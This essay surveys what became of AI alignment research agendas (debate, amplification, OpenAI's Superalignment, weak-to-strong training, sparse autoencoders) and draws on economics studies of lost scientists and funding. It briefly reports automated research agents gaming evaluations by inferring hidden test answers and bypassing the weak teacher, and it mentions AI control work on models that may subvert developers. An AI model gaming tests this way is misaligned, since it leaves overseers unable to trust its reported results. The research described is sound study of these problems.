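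The founders considered joining an AI company but decided against it. They wanted to be free to raise the alarm if they found only obstacles, and they thought safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches. One drawback of independence is that companies may withhold their best models from outsiders whose security is weak. Resolution drew its first staff from the government team and from Timaeus, so part of its growth is a loss to groups that were already doing this work.

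### Amplification

Suppose an AI assistant can reliably judge one section of a contract but not the whole document. A person could ask it about ten sections separately and combine the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to give the combined answer in a single call, and the person uses ten calls to the new assistant to answer a harder question. After three such rounds, one call replaces a thousand of the original ones. But if each original call has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a thousand calls have about a 63% chance of including at least one error.

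Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed this method, amplification, in 2018. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats it as a close relative of debate, along with "factored cognition", an idea from the nonprofit Ought. Factored cognition means dividing a hard task into pieces, each of which a person can solve in a manageable time. Amplification works only if such a division is possible.

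Ought set out to test whether hard problems can be solved by splitting them into small pieces and working on each one separately. Language models were still weak, so at first Ought used people, each of whom saw only one piece of a problem. When the models improved, Ought built Elicit, an assistant that searches scientific papers and summarizes their findings. Elicit became a separate company in 2023 and is now much better known than Ought.

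Elicit's users still benefit from the idea of splitting a question into steps they can inspect. But Ought gave up the larger experiment without establishing whether thousands of small judgments can add up to a sound answer to a question that nobody could answer alone. Amplification needs this to be possible in order to supervise systems more capable than people. A literature search seldom tests it, because a user who doubts the answer can read the papers.

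Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where he also stopped relying on steps that people can follow. A model trained on millions of sensor readings to predict when a dam will fail, for example, may use patterns that no engineer could put into words. Dividing the question "Is the dam safe?" into pieces that engineers understand would then miss those patterns. ARC worked on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of training a model to report such knowledge honestly even in the worst case.

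Amplification therefore had no one like Irving, who kept producing new versions of debate. Its best-known advocate had moved to a harder problem, and the organization that tested its main assumption had found customers. ARC is growing, according to Resolution. Resolution also lists both amplification and debate among the subjects it might take up.

### The Superalignment pledge

Superalignment depended on a large share of OpenAI's computers, so it was harder to move to a new institution than theoretical work on debate. OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would try to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's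 work. It would use scalable oversight to provide feedback on tasks that people find hard to judge. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

OpenAI promised the effort a share of its computing power, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but nobody seems to have settled what this meant. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1–2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

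About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. It got a much smaller share of a budget that the company revised every quarter, and when it asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a later *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%. OpenAI could have started with that share and still kept its promise by providing most of the computing power in the fourth year, but it dissolved the team after ten months.

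In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20% of computing power for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post that NDTV reproduced. The original announcement gives him some support, since it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it reserved the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional. Altman's version is much broader, and OpenAI could have met it without giving the Superalignment team any computing power.

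### A weak teacher and a strong student

The team's best-known experiment appeared in December 2023. People will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, but no such systems existed to practice on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) therefore used a small model to stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman system.

They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out the best it could do. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

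PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only reproduced its supervisor's answers would score 0.

The student models nearly always did better than their teachers. When a model at the level of GPT-2, from 2019, supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. This is probably because a large model already has much of the ability a task requires, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which task to do. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confident answers, even when they differed from the teacher's. For the largest difference in size between student and teacher, this raised the median share of the gap recovered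 from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The method did worst on the task that mattered most, which was training reward models. Chatbot developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use it to shape the chatbot's behavior. On OpenAI's own data for this task, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The team also tried an idea close to amplification, in which a small model trains a slightly larger one, which then trains a still larger one. This helped with chess puzzles and a little with language tasks, but not with reward modeling.

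The analogy was also flawed because the large models had learned from human-written text and had already seen human-level answers to the questions that the weak teacher got wrong. A superhuman system may have no examples of superhuman answers to learn from. Burns and colleagues offered their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also examined a danger that Christiano had identified at ARC, that a model might learn to predict what its supervisor would say even when the model knows better. The student models did pick up some of the errors of the weaker models that taught them, though larger students picked up fewer.

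### Did OpenAI absorb the work?

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". According to Kahn, OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company.

OpenAI described the change as integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). In Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said the change had begun "weeks ago", before the resignations. Both accounts could be true if managers had begun moving the work before they told everyone that the team was over.

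Some of the work continued. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported that some of the remaining researchers had joined teams where they could pursue similar projects. But she also quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI's governance staff that April, as saying that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of advanced AI were still there. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and the 30 people he counted were not all on the Superalignment team. By August 2024, at least five of the twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper had left, including Sutskever, Leike and the first author, Collin Burns.

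The research problems changed as well. In their reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that emphasized testing the models then in development much more than theorizing about how to make future ones safe. That approach is reasonable, since researchers can learn a lot from real systems, but OpenAI had set up the team to prepare for systems that did not exist yet. The company absorbed a number of the team's people and projects, but the program ended, along with its deadline and its own claim on the company's computers.

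Superalignment had also depended heavily on one patron, Sutskever. Kahn's sources said only he had enough influence to get the team computing power. He voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and stopped coming to work when Altman returned within days. Five sources said the team's shortage of computing power then got worse. One said it had been bad from the beginning, which would make the boardroom fight a less important cause. The Illinois cyberneticians had depended on two Air Force officials in much the same way.

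### The automated researcher at Anthropic

Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, went to Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who had been leading its alignment work, followed in August 2024 but left within six months, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Earlier safety researchers from OpenAI had founded Anthropic, so they joined former colleagues at a company with large models and the chips to run them.

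In April 2026 Leike and Kirchner returned to the 2023 problem with an automated researcher of the kind Superalignment had promised. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on improving weak-to-strong training. Each copy proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared its findings with the others. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best method recovered 23% of the gap. Claude's best method recovered 97% after five days and about $18,000.

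These figures are not directly comparable with the roughly 10% from 2023, because the models and data were different. The methods also worked less well on other tasks than the headline number suggests. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on code, and that the second-best made results on code worse. The researchers tested only one of the leading ideas on a full-scale commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no significant improvement.

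The agents also cheated. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the weak teacher. Others worked out the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks and disqualified the ones they found, but the agents invented new ones after each fix.

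A larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten faults that public tests can already measure, such as deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's rules. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small open model, and saw how their methods scored. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could work for up to 48 hours. They could not train the small model to copy a better one.

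For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of seven of these faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea once and could not improve it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human ideas only 20% on average. But Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one, so the average makes people look worse than they were. More surprisingly, giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help them.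 Some agents cheated in this study too, in 2.4% of 1,601 monitored runs.

The closest match to the original plan was a smaller test in which a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to repair an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Its repairs closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet needed only about 2,400 training examples, but the researchers did not measure any faults beyond the ten it was trying to fix.

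OpenAI had given itself until mid-2027 to solve superintelligence alignment. By late 2026, its former employees and their new colleagues had built an automated researcher that does very well when a reliable score exists. Much of alignment research has no such score, and Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided that part. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated research could persuade people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone, because they can make mistakes that their human supervisors cannot spot.

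Debate and weak-to-strong training could both help with this. If a person cannot tell whether an automated researcher's argument is sound, debate could reward a second system for attacking it. Anthropic's researchers hope instead that better weak-to-strong methods will let them train AI to evaluate research that has no clear measure of success. Resolution is also counting on automated research, and its founders cite the worries of Bowkis and colleagues when discussing their own plans.

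### OpenAI's later reorganizations

OpenAI has broken up other safety teams since 2024, though this does not necessarily mean it abandoned a research program each time. In early 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August.

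Reports differ on what the team did. Platformer describes its job as promoting the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a company description that sounds more technical, about making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Neither report mentions a method or set of problems distinctive to the team. There is little sign that a research program ended when OpenAI lost this small group with a broad purpose.

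The Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies having disbanded that summer, had the definite task of assessing catastrophic risks, and that work continued. The Next Web reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of a model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a level the company calls critical. OpenAI says that the leaders now responsible for the separate risks all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, now studies what happens when AI systems improve themselves. The reorganization may have weakened the team's authority to stop a release, but it did not end any research program, and other laboratories test for the same dangers.

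## Do alignment agendas that are declared dead stay dead?

Debate, Superalignment and agent foundations are well documented because people cared enough to follow them, which may make survival look more common than it is. A broader and much rougher sample comes from the yearly "shallow reviews", in which a few people try to list every active agenda in technical AI safety. The first, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), complained that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed", and included a "graveyard" of ideas that seemed to be dead. Readers can use the two reviews published since then to check what became of those ideas.

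### How the reviewers work

The 2023 review included an agenda if the author had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. The author expected the review to contain more than ten inaccurate claims. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the reviewers spent about an hour on each entry and chose new agendas by "vibes". The latest edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), took about two hours per entry. Software collected more than 3,000 links, a language model filtered them conservatively, and people reviewed the rest by hand. According to *Methodology*, the team also contacted people from most of the agendas that seemed inactive, in case it had missed something. The later lists of dead agendas are therefore probably more reliable than the first.

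All three reviews cover only public work, so by their measure MIRI's secret program of 2017 to 2020 would have had no output, even while it was the institute's main project.

The categories also change every year. In 2025 Arb Research grouped agendas less by the people behind them and more by the type of solution, which makes the descendants of a person's program harder to find. For example, the 2024 review had an entry for the descendants of shard theory, which treats an agent's behavior as the product of many small learned influences, or "shards". That entry included gradient routing, a way of confining a skill to one part of a network so that developers can remove it. The 2025 edition lists gradient routing under "unlearning" and includes shard theory only as a cross-reference, although the researchers were still working.

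A reader also found errors in the 2025 edition. It gave invented titles to three papers from the company AE Studio, although the links led to real work, and it listed a nonexistent critique of the company with a placeholder link. The reader suspected that a language model had made the errors, and Arb Research corrected them. Some duplicates remain, including at least two among the 57 outputs under red-teaming, the practice of attacking models to find their faults. Readers can use the counts to tell a busy agenda from an empty one, but a difference between four outputs and six means very little.

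### The graveyard of 2023

The table tracks seventeen entries from the graveyard, which also appeared separately in *Appendices to the live agendas* (2023). The numbers are output counts from the 2025 edition, because the 2024 reviewers gave none. An output is usually a paper or a blog post. Each number covers all the outputs under a heading, and often only a small share of them descend from the idea in the first column.

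An entry counts as continued if a 2025 heading uses its name, relabeled if a heading with another name covers much the same idea, absorbed if the idea appears only as part of something broader, and silent if neither the idea nor a clear successor appears.

| Entry in 2023 | In the 2024 review | Nearest heading in 2025 | Outputs | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Active, mainly at Google DeepMind | Debate | 6 | Continued |
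| Automation of semantic interpretability (AI proposes what parts of a network mean) | Tools for explaining AI | AI explanations of AIs | 5 | Relabeled |
| Aligning narrowly superhuman models (practice on models that beat people at one task) | Weak-to-strong generalization | Weak-to-strong generalization | 4 | Relabeled |
| Provably beneficial AI (machines that learn what people want) | Assistance games | Assistance games | 5 | Relabeled |
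| Amplification | A note on a related method | Supervising AIs improving AIs | 8 | Absorbed |
| Logical inductors | None | Tiling agents | 4 | Absorbed |
| Quantilizers | Mild optimization | Mild optimization | 4 | Absorbed |
| Impact measures (penalties for large side effects) | Formal work on power-seeking | Behavior alignment theory | 10 | Absorbed |
| Oracle AI (systems that only answer questions) | Part of work on provably safe AI | Scientist AI | 2 | Absorbed |
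| Tool AI (systems that people operate like ordinary software) | Part of one company's agenda | None | None | Absorbed |
| EleutherAI's assistants for alignment researchers | Similar work by others | Black-box make-AI-solve-it | 12 | Absorbed |
| Ambitious value learning (learning human values well enough for a superintelligence to act on) | None | None | None | Silent |
| HCH (a person who delegates questions to copies of the same person, who do likewise) | One successor | None | None | Silent |
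| Market-making (one model predicts a person's conclusion, another argues to change it) | None | None | None | Silent |
| Redwood Research's interpretability work | None | None | None | Silent |
| Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives | None | None | None | Silent |
| A project by young researchers around MIRI | None | None | None | Silent |

Eleven of the seventeen left some trace in 2025, but only debate had a heading under its old name.

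Debate did not belong in the 2023 review's graveyard. Its entry says that debate "is now called Critiques and ERO", where ERO presumably stands for externalized reasoning oversight, which means having a model reason in plain language and checking what it writes. But the same review listed doubly-efficient debate among DeepMind's outputs for the year and described a project at Anthropic and New York University as "debate 2.0". The next review listed externalized reasoning oversight among agendas with no public output. In 2025, debate had six outputs, and chain-of-thought monitoring, which is closely related to externalized reasoning oversight, had 17. Debate and externalized reasoning oversight were always separate lines of work, and Irving and others had kept working on debate after he left OpenAI.

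At least two other entries were active when they were listed in the graveyard. One was the automation of semantic interpretability. Elsewhere, the 2023 review cited experiments in which larger models interpreted smaller ones. By 2025, Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 15 to 30 people were working full-time on AI explanations of AI. The other was provably beneficial AI. The review's entry on reward learning described researchers who were still trying to steer the field toward "provably beneficial systems".

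The reviewers misjudged the state of these three programs, so these cases are weak evidence that dead programs come back. A better example would be a program that revived after a period of real inactivity, but a list that begins in 2023 covers too little time to include many.

### What absorption looks like

Absorption can leave very little of the original idea. For quantilizers, which pick at random among high-scoring actions, the nearest heading in 2025 is mild optimization, which covers any attempt to stop an AI from pushing a goal too far. None of the four outputs under that heading has quantilizers in its title. Three are by Roland Pihlakas, one of them with a coauthor. They address the same problem with a different solution, based on homeostasis, the way a living body keeps quantities such as temperature within a healthy range. Someone who considers quantilizers a separate program would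 call it silent.

By contrast, the reviews make logical induction look less active than it is. They give it no heading, but it underlies Demski's newest work on trust between agents. Arb Research sorts papers mainly by their goals, so a mathematical tool can drop off the list while people are still using it regularly.

Even one misclassified paper can make a count misleading. Scientist AI, the nearest successor to oracle AI, is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for powerful systems that model the world without acting in it. Arb Research lists two outputs for it, but judging by its title, the second is about "AI scientist systems" that automate research, which is a different subject.

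### The silent entries

When HCH was put in the graveyard, the reviewers pointed to a successor called question-answer counterfactual intervals, which tried to have an AI work out its own objective from a fully mathematical definition. In 2024 they found one output from the project and $55,000 in publicly announced funding. A year later it was no longer on the list either.

Redwood Research outlived its program, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in this history. It moved from interpretability to AI control, which assumes that a model may be trying to subvert its developers and looks for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. In 2023, control was mostly Redwood's subject. By 2025, Arb Research listed OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute as working on it alongside Redwood, and counted 22 outputs. Ending the interpretability work may have been a loss, but it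 freed staff who helped start a program that other organizations joined.

The young researchers around MIRI studied the "sharp left turn", a feared point at which an AI's abilities suddenly generalize much further than its good behavior. They published a postmortem in 2023. Thomas Kwa, who was associated with the project, is still in AI safety but now works on evaluations, and is the first author of a paper on the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

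### How much is judgment?

The number of survivors depends heavily on how strictly one defines survival. If an agenda must keep its original name, only one of the seventeen entries survived. A lenient reader could count fourteen survivors by adding three of the silent entries to the eleven already counted. Those three could be included because ambitious value learning resembles assistance games, HCH is the ideal that amplification approximates, and many groups do interpretability research even though Redwood moved on. Only market-making, the robots and the MIRI project would then remain in the silent group.

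Even the count for debate depends on how papers are classified. At least four of its outputs also appear under a second heading. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and a paper on red-teaming through debates between agents are not listed under debate, and adding them would raise the total from six to eight.

The reviewers' notes are some guide to which ideas survived. For ten of the seventeen entries, the reviewers hinted at where the work might have gone. Later work could be found for eight of those ten, compared with three of the seven entries without a hint. The comparison is somewhat circular, since the hints also make a successor easier to find.

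Agendas listed as live did not always survive either. The 2023 review included Rubi Hudson's work on preventing a predictive AI from manipulating events to make its predictions come true, and research on the boundaries between agents and their surroundings. Neither had a heading in 2025. The author had noted that the live agendas "have changed completely" in five years. An entry in the graveyard is therefore weaker evidence about an idea's prospects than one might expect, especially for small projects with one or two researchers.

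The sample is itself biased, because a list of dead agendas can only include ideas that somebody remembers. It omits any agenda that one person pursued for six months and never named, and such agendas are probably the most likely to vanish completely. The figure of eleven out of seventeen is therefore best read as a rate for ideas that were once well known.

The counts also don't measure progress. The 2024 reviewers warned that "activity is not the same as progress" after a commenter argued that the length of the list would mislead people. In Lakatos's terms, an output count can show that people are still adjusting a program's protective belt, but not whether the adjustments have led to new predictions.

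### The later graveyards

The 2024 graveyard lists mostly organizations and people, whereas the 2023 one listed mostly ideas. The 2024 entries include the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI's agent foundations team and fourteen people under "Old-school OpenAI", including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman. The reviewers noted that some former members of the MIRI team were still working on alignment elsewhere. In 2025 Arb Research counted ten outputs under agent foundations and four under tiling agents, although some were by people who had never been at MIRI.

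David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge was in the 2024 graveyard too, but he had moved to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and the same review listed his laboratory there as active. The graveyard also included a project by the Alignment of Complex Systems group on how language models interact. The group reappeared in 2025 under a broader heading, the theory of aligning several AIs at once, which listed twelve outputs.

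The reviewers declared only "the name" of OpenAI's Superalignment team dead, and this wording led to an argument. A reader asked whether the team itself had gone too. One reviewer replied that another OpenAI group was continuing relevant work, but the reader had seen nothing new from OpenAI on the automated alignment researcher. They had started from different parts of the program, and both were largely right. They eventually agreed that the agenda was alive elsewhere in the field.

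Arb Research's short 2025 graveyard list includes half of FAIR, Meta's long-running AI research laboratory, and the "science of evals", the attempt to make tests of AI systems more scientifically rigorous. Yet testing had grown so much that Arb Research gave it a top-level section, with 34 outputs under capability tests alone. The reviewers also added "but see" to the science of evals entry, so they evidently had doubts about declaring this agenda dead too.

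### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a tool for splitting a neural network's internal activity into features that people can read, such as "this text is in French". Their history comes closer than any entry in these lists of dead agendas to showing what happens when one large backer withdraws from a program that has many.

The difficulty is that a network handles far more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, so the concepts overlap. Write *x* for the list of numbers at one point in the network. A sparse autoencoder approximates it as a sum,

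*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …,

where each *d* is a fixed pattern that stands for one feature and each *f* is the strength of that feature, which is usually zero. In a common version, training reduces

(error in reconstructing *x*)² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …),

and the constant *λ* sets how strongly to favor explanations with little activity.

Suppose that *x* has only two numbers but the network uses three features: French with the pattern (1, 0), computer code with (0, 1) and anger with (0.6, 0.8). The activity (1.2, 1.6) could mean French at strength 1.2 together with code at 1.6, or anger alone at strength 2. Both reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the strengths add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the autoencoder identifies the text as angry. This is a reasonable guess if most texts involve only a few of the possible features, but the calculation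 doesn't guarantee that the network itself uses anger as a unit.

No single institution owns this program. The 2024 reviewers described its funders as "everyone, roughly". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published large studies, and DeepMind had released Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma models.

In 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. A downstream task is a practical use of a method, such as recognizing a harmful request. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may produce features that look meaningful but are less useful for such a task than a simpler tool such as a probe, which is a classifier that researchers train directly on the network's activity. The team published its disappointing results together with its decision to deprioritize the research, whereas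 MIRI had given outsiders almost nothing to learn from when it dropped its secret program.

DeepMind kept working on interpretability. Neel Nanda and others there later argued for "pragmatic" interpretability, which applies light tools such as probes to concrete safety problems and judges the tools by their results. In 2025, Arb Research listed three outputs under that heading and 44 under sparse coding, its name for work on sparse autoencoders and similar methods. It estimated that 50 to 100 people were working full-time on sparse coding, compared with 10 to 50 in the previous review.

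These figures suggest the program did not collapse when DeepMind lost interest. But they cover the twelve months from the end of November 2024, and many of the papers must have been under way before DeepMind announced its decision. Nanda himself coauthored at least two of the 44. A count for 2026 would be a better test, since most work begun before the announcement should have appeared by now.

The total also includes some of the method's critics. One paper reports that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, which is a problem if the features are supposed to be the network's real components. Arb Research lists it as both an output of the program and a critique of it. Another output argues that a related tool, the transcoder, works better. Other critiques include a paper whose title states that sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized networks, which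 have not yet learned anything. If so, readable features are not enough to show that the method has found something the network learned. Such criticism is a healthy sign in a research program, but because the total includes it, 44 is a poor measure of how many people still believe in this one.

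## What does the loss of people, money or a laboratory do to a line of research?

Google DeepMind moved away from sparse autoencoders because its results were disappointing. If other researchers now lose interest too, the cause could be either DeepMind's withdrawal or those same results. Most cases in this history have this problem because institutions tend to abandon programs already in trouble. A later decline therefore doesn't show how much harm the abandonment did.

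Economists get around this by looking for natural experiments, events that take a colleague, a building or a grant away from some researchers for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. They then compare those researchers with similar ones who lost nothing. Suppose one group's output falls from 100 papers a year to 90 after a loss, while a comparison group's falls from 100 to 97 over the same years. The first group would probably have declined a little anyway, and the loss accounts for the rest:

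(90 − 100) − (97 − 100) = −7.

This calculation, known as difference in differences, is reliable only if the two groups were on similar paths before the loss, which economists can check by comparing their output in earlier years.

### Coauthors of scientists who died suddenly

A leading scientist's sudden death has nothing to do with whether the field was running out of ideas. In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 such deaths among American life scientists between 1979 and 2003. The "superstars" were in roughly the top 5% of their profession by measures such as citations, grants and prizes, and all were 67 or younger and still doing research when they died. They had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools. The economists matched 96% of these coauthors with someone at a similar career stage and with a similar publication record who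 had worked with a superstar who did not die.

After a star's death, the output of the star's coauthors, weighted toward papers in prominent journals, fell by 5–8% relative to the comparison group. The lower figure excludes papers written with the star, so it doesn't just reflect the end of joint projects. The drop took three or four years to become clear. Azoulay and his colleagues found no sign of recovery, although they could follow the coauthors of the last stars to die for only about three years.

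Most of these coauthors were not working with the star when the star died. On average, they had written fewer than three papers with the star, the last about nine years earlier. They don't seem to have lost a patron either, since coauthors of stars with connections to federal grant committees suffered no more than others, and neither did coauthors at the star's institution.

Having similar research topics mattered much more. The quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost a further 11–12%. Losses also tended to be larger when the star was heavily cited, but not when the star was especially well funded. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas, but could not rule out the loss of some other kinds of help, such as influence with journal editors.

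### Newcomers to a dead star's field

Most people who work on a subject have never written a paper with its leading figure. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) therefore covers everyone who published on the topics of leading scientists who had died. It uses 452 deaths between 1975 and 2003, and its main results held for both sudden and expected deaths.

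The economists built a small subfield around each paper that a star scientist had led in the last five years of life, using software from the medical database PubMed to find the articles closest in subject. The biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had led twelve such papers and so had twelve subfields. For one of them, a paper on how budding yeast forms spores, the software found 72 related articles. The comparison subfields were built around papers from the same journal and year by similar scientists who were still alive. One of those matched to the yeast paper was about hepatitis C. The economists compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 that had not. The software does not use citations or collaborations to match articles, so it can also find successors with no personal link to the star.

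In subfields where a star died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% less and everyone else published 8.6% more. Both effects grew over time. Five years after the death, the additional papers by others made up for the collaborators' missing ones.

These findings are compatible with the lasting losses in *Superstar Extinction* because collaborators wrote only about 11% of the articles in a typical subfield. In a subfield that had produced 100 articles, their output would fall from 11 to 8.7, while other people's would rise from 89 to 96.7. The total would be about 105, close to the 5% overall increase that the economists estimated, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

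The earlier study counts everything a coauthor publishes, while the later one counts only collaborators' papers on the star's own topics. The drop is much larger in the later study, which suggests that many collaborators moved to other subjects and kept publishing. The samples differ, however, so the comparison is rough.

The newcomers' work was unusually good, at least as measured by citations. The number of their papers among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers did not rise. Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield before, so they were not the star's old rivals. They worked on the subfield's central questions, but the growth came entirely from papers that cited nothing else in the subfield.

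Research on a star's problems can therefore do well after the star dies, even though the star's own research program does not. The newcomers kept the questions but brought much of their knowledge from elsewhere. Judging by another measure, based on what later papers cited, they seem to have added new ideas without pushing the old ones aside.

Azoulay and colleagues then asked why the newcomers had stayed away while the star was alive. Stars rarely controlled money or journals directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the federal committees that judge grant applications, and only three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge someone so eminent, since the growth was concentrated in the subfields of the more highly cited stars. Growth was also weaker where researchers formed a close-knit group or where the star's collaborators helped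 to award grants. That evidence is only suggestive because many of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

The newcomers published more in the subfields of the star scientists who had died and less in others, but their total output did not rise. One subfield therefore probably recovered by drawing work away from another.

### People and buildings in Germany

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and during the Second World War Allied bombs destroyed many of their buildings. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing targeted weak researchers or departments, so Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, could use them to test whether science depends more on people or on facilities.

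Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments later recovered. If output followed a bell curve, the loss of scientists would move a department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the loss of facilities would move it to about the 48th. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage because stars attract other successful scientists.

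A research group can rebuild its premises more easily than it can replace its best people. But this comparison is between losses of equal percentages, not equal costs, and a tenth of a department's scientists may be worth far more than a tenth of its laboratories. Good premises don't bring a program back, and the building of the Biological Computer Laboratory outlasted the laboratory by about fifteen years. Departments also needed someone willing to pay for reconstruction. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, it had no reason to restore the computing power it had withheld.

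Waldinger measured what happened to departments, not to their research programs. Many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and continued their work abroad, so a permanent loss for a German university could be a gain for an American or British one. His results are therefore strong evidence about founding institutions that lose people, but much weaker evidence about what happens to a program after its institution abandons it. Studying that would require following the scientists to the places where they continued their work.

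### Cuts in funding

Governments may cut a field's budget because its research has become less promising, which again makes it hard to tell what the cut itself caused. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues therefore looked for sudden drops in individual federal funding programs, each tied to a narrow field such as cardiovascular disease. They counted only temporary drops of at least 40%, and gave evidence that these were unrelated to the scientific opportunities in the field. For scale, they note that the government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million in 2004, or about 43%.

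They followed about 18,000 people who had worked on research grants at 22 American universities, using records from 2001 to 2017. The comparison group consisted of researchers whose fields never had such a cut. The cuts had very different effects on different kinds of output:

| Outcome for researchers in a field with a cut | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Total research funding | down 14% |
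| Private funding, in fields that receive any | up 29% |
| Publications | down about 15% |
| Chance of founding a high-tech startup | down by about 80% of the average rate |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | roughly doubled |

The lost publications tended to be often-cited basic research in leading journals. The additional patents tended to be cited less and to have narrower uses. Few researchers start a company in any given year, so the 80% drop is small in absolute terms.

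The cut in public money changed who paid for the research and what they got in return. Private sponsors usually get broad rights to the results, while federal grants leave researchers much freer to publish them or start a company. When a private firm owned one of the patents, that firm had paid for the research in more than 40% of cases, compared with 1.6% expected by chance. An abandoned program that finds a commercial sponsor may keep its people but publish less of what they learn. In AI alignment, the obvious commercial sponsors are the AI companies, which have their own reasons for keeping results private.

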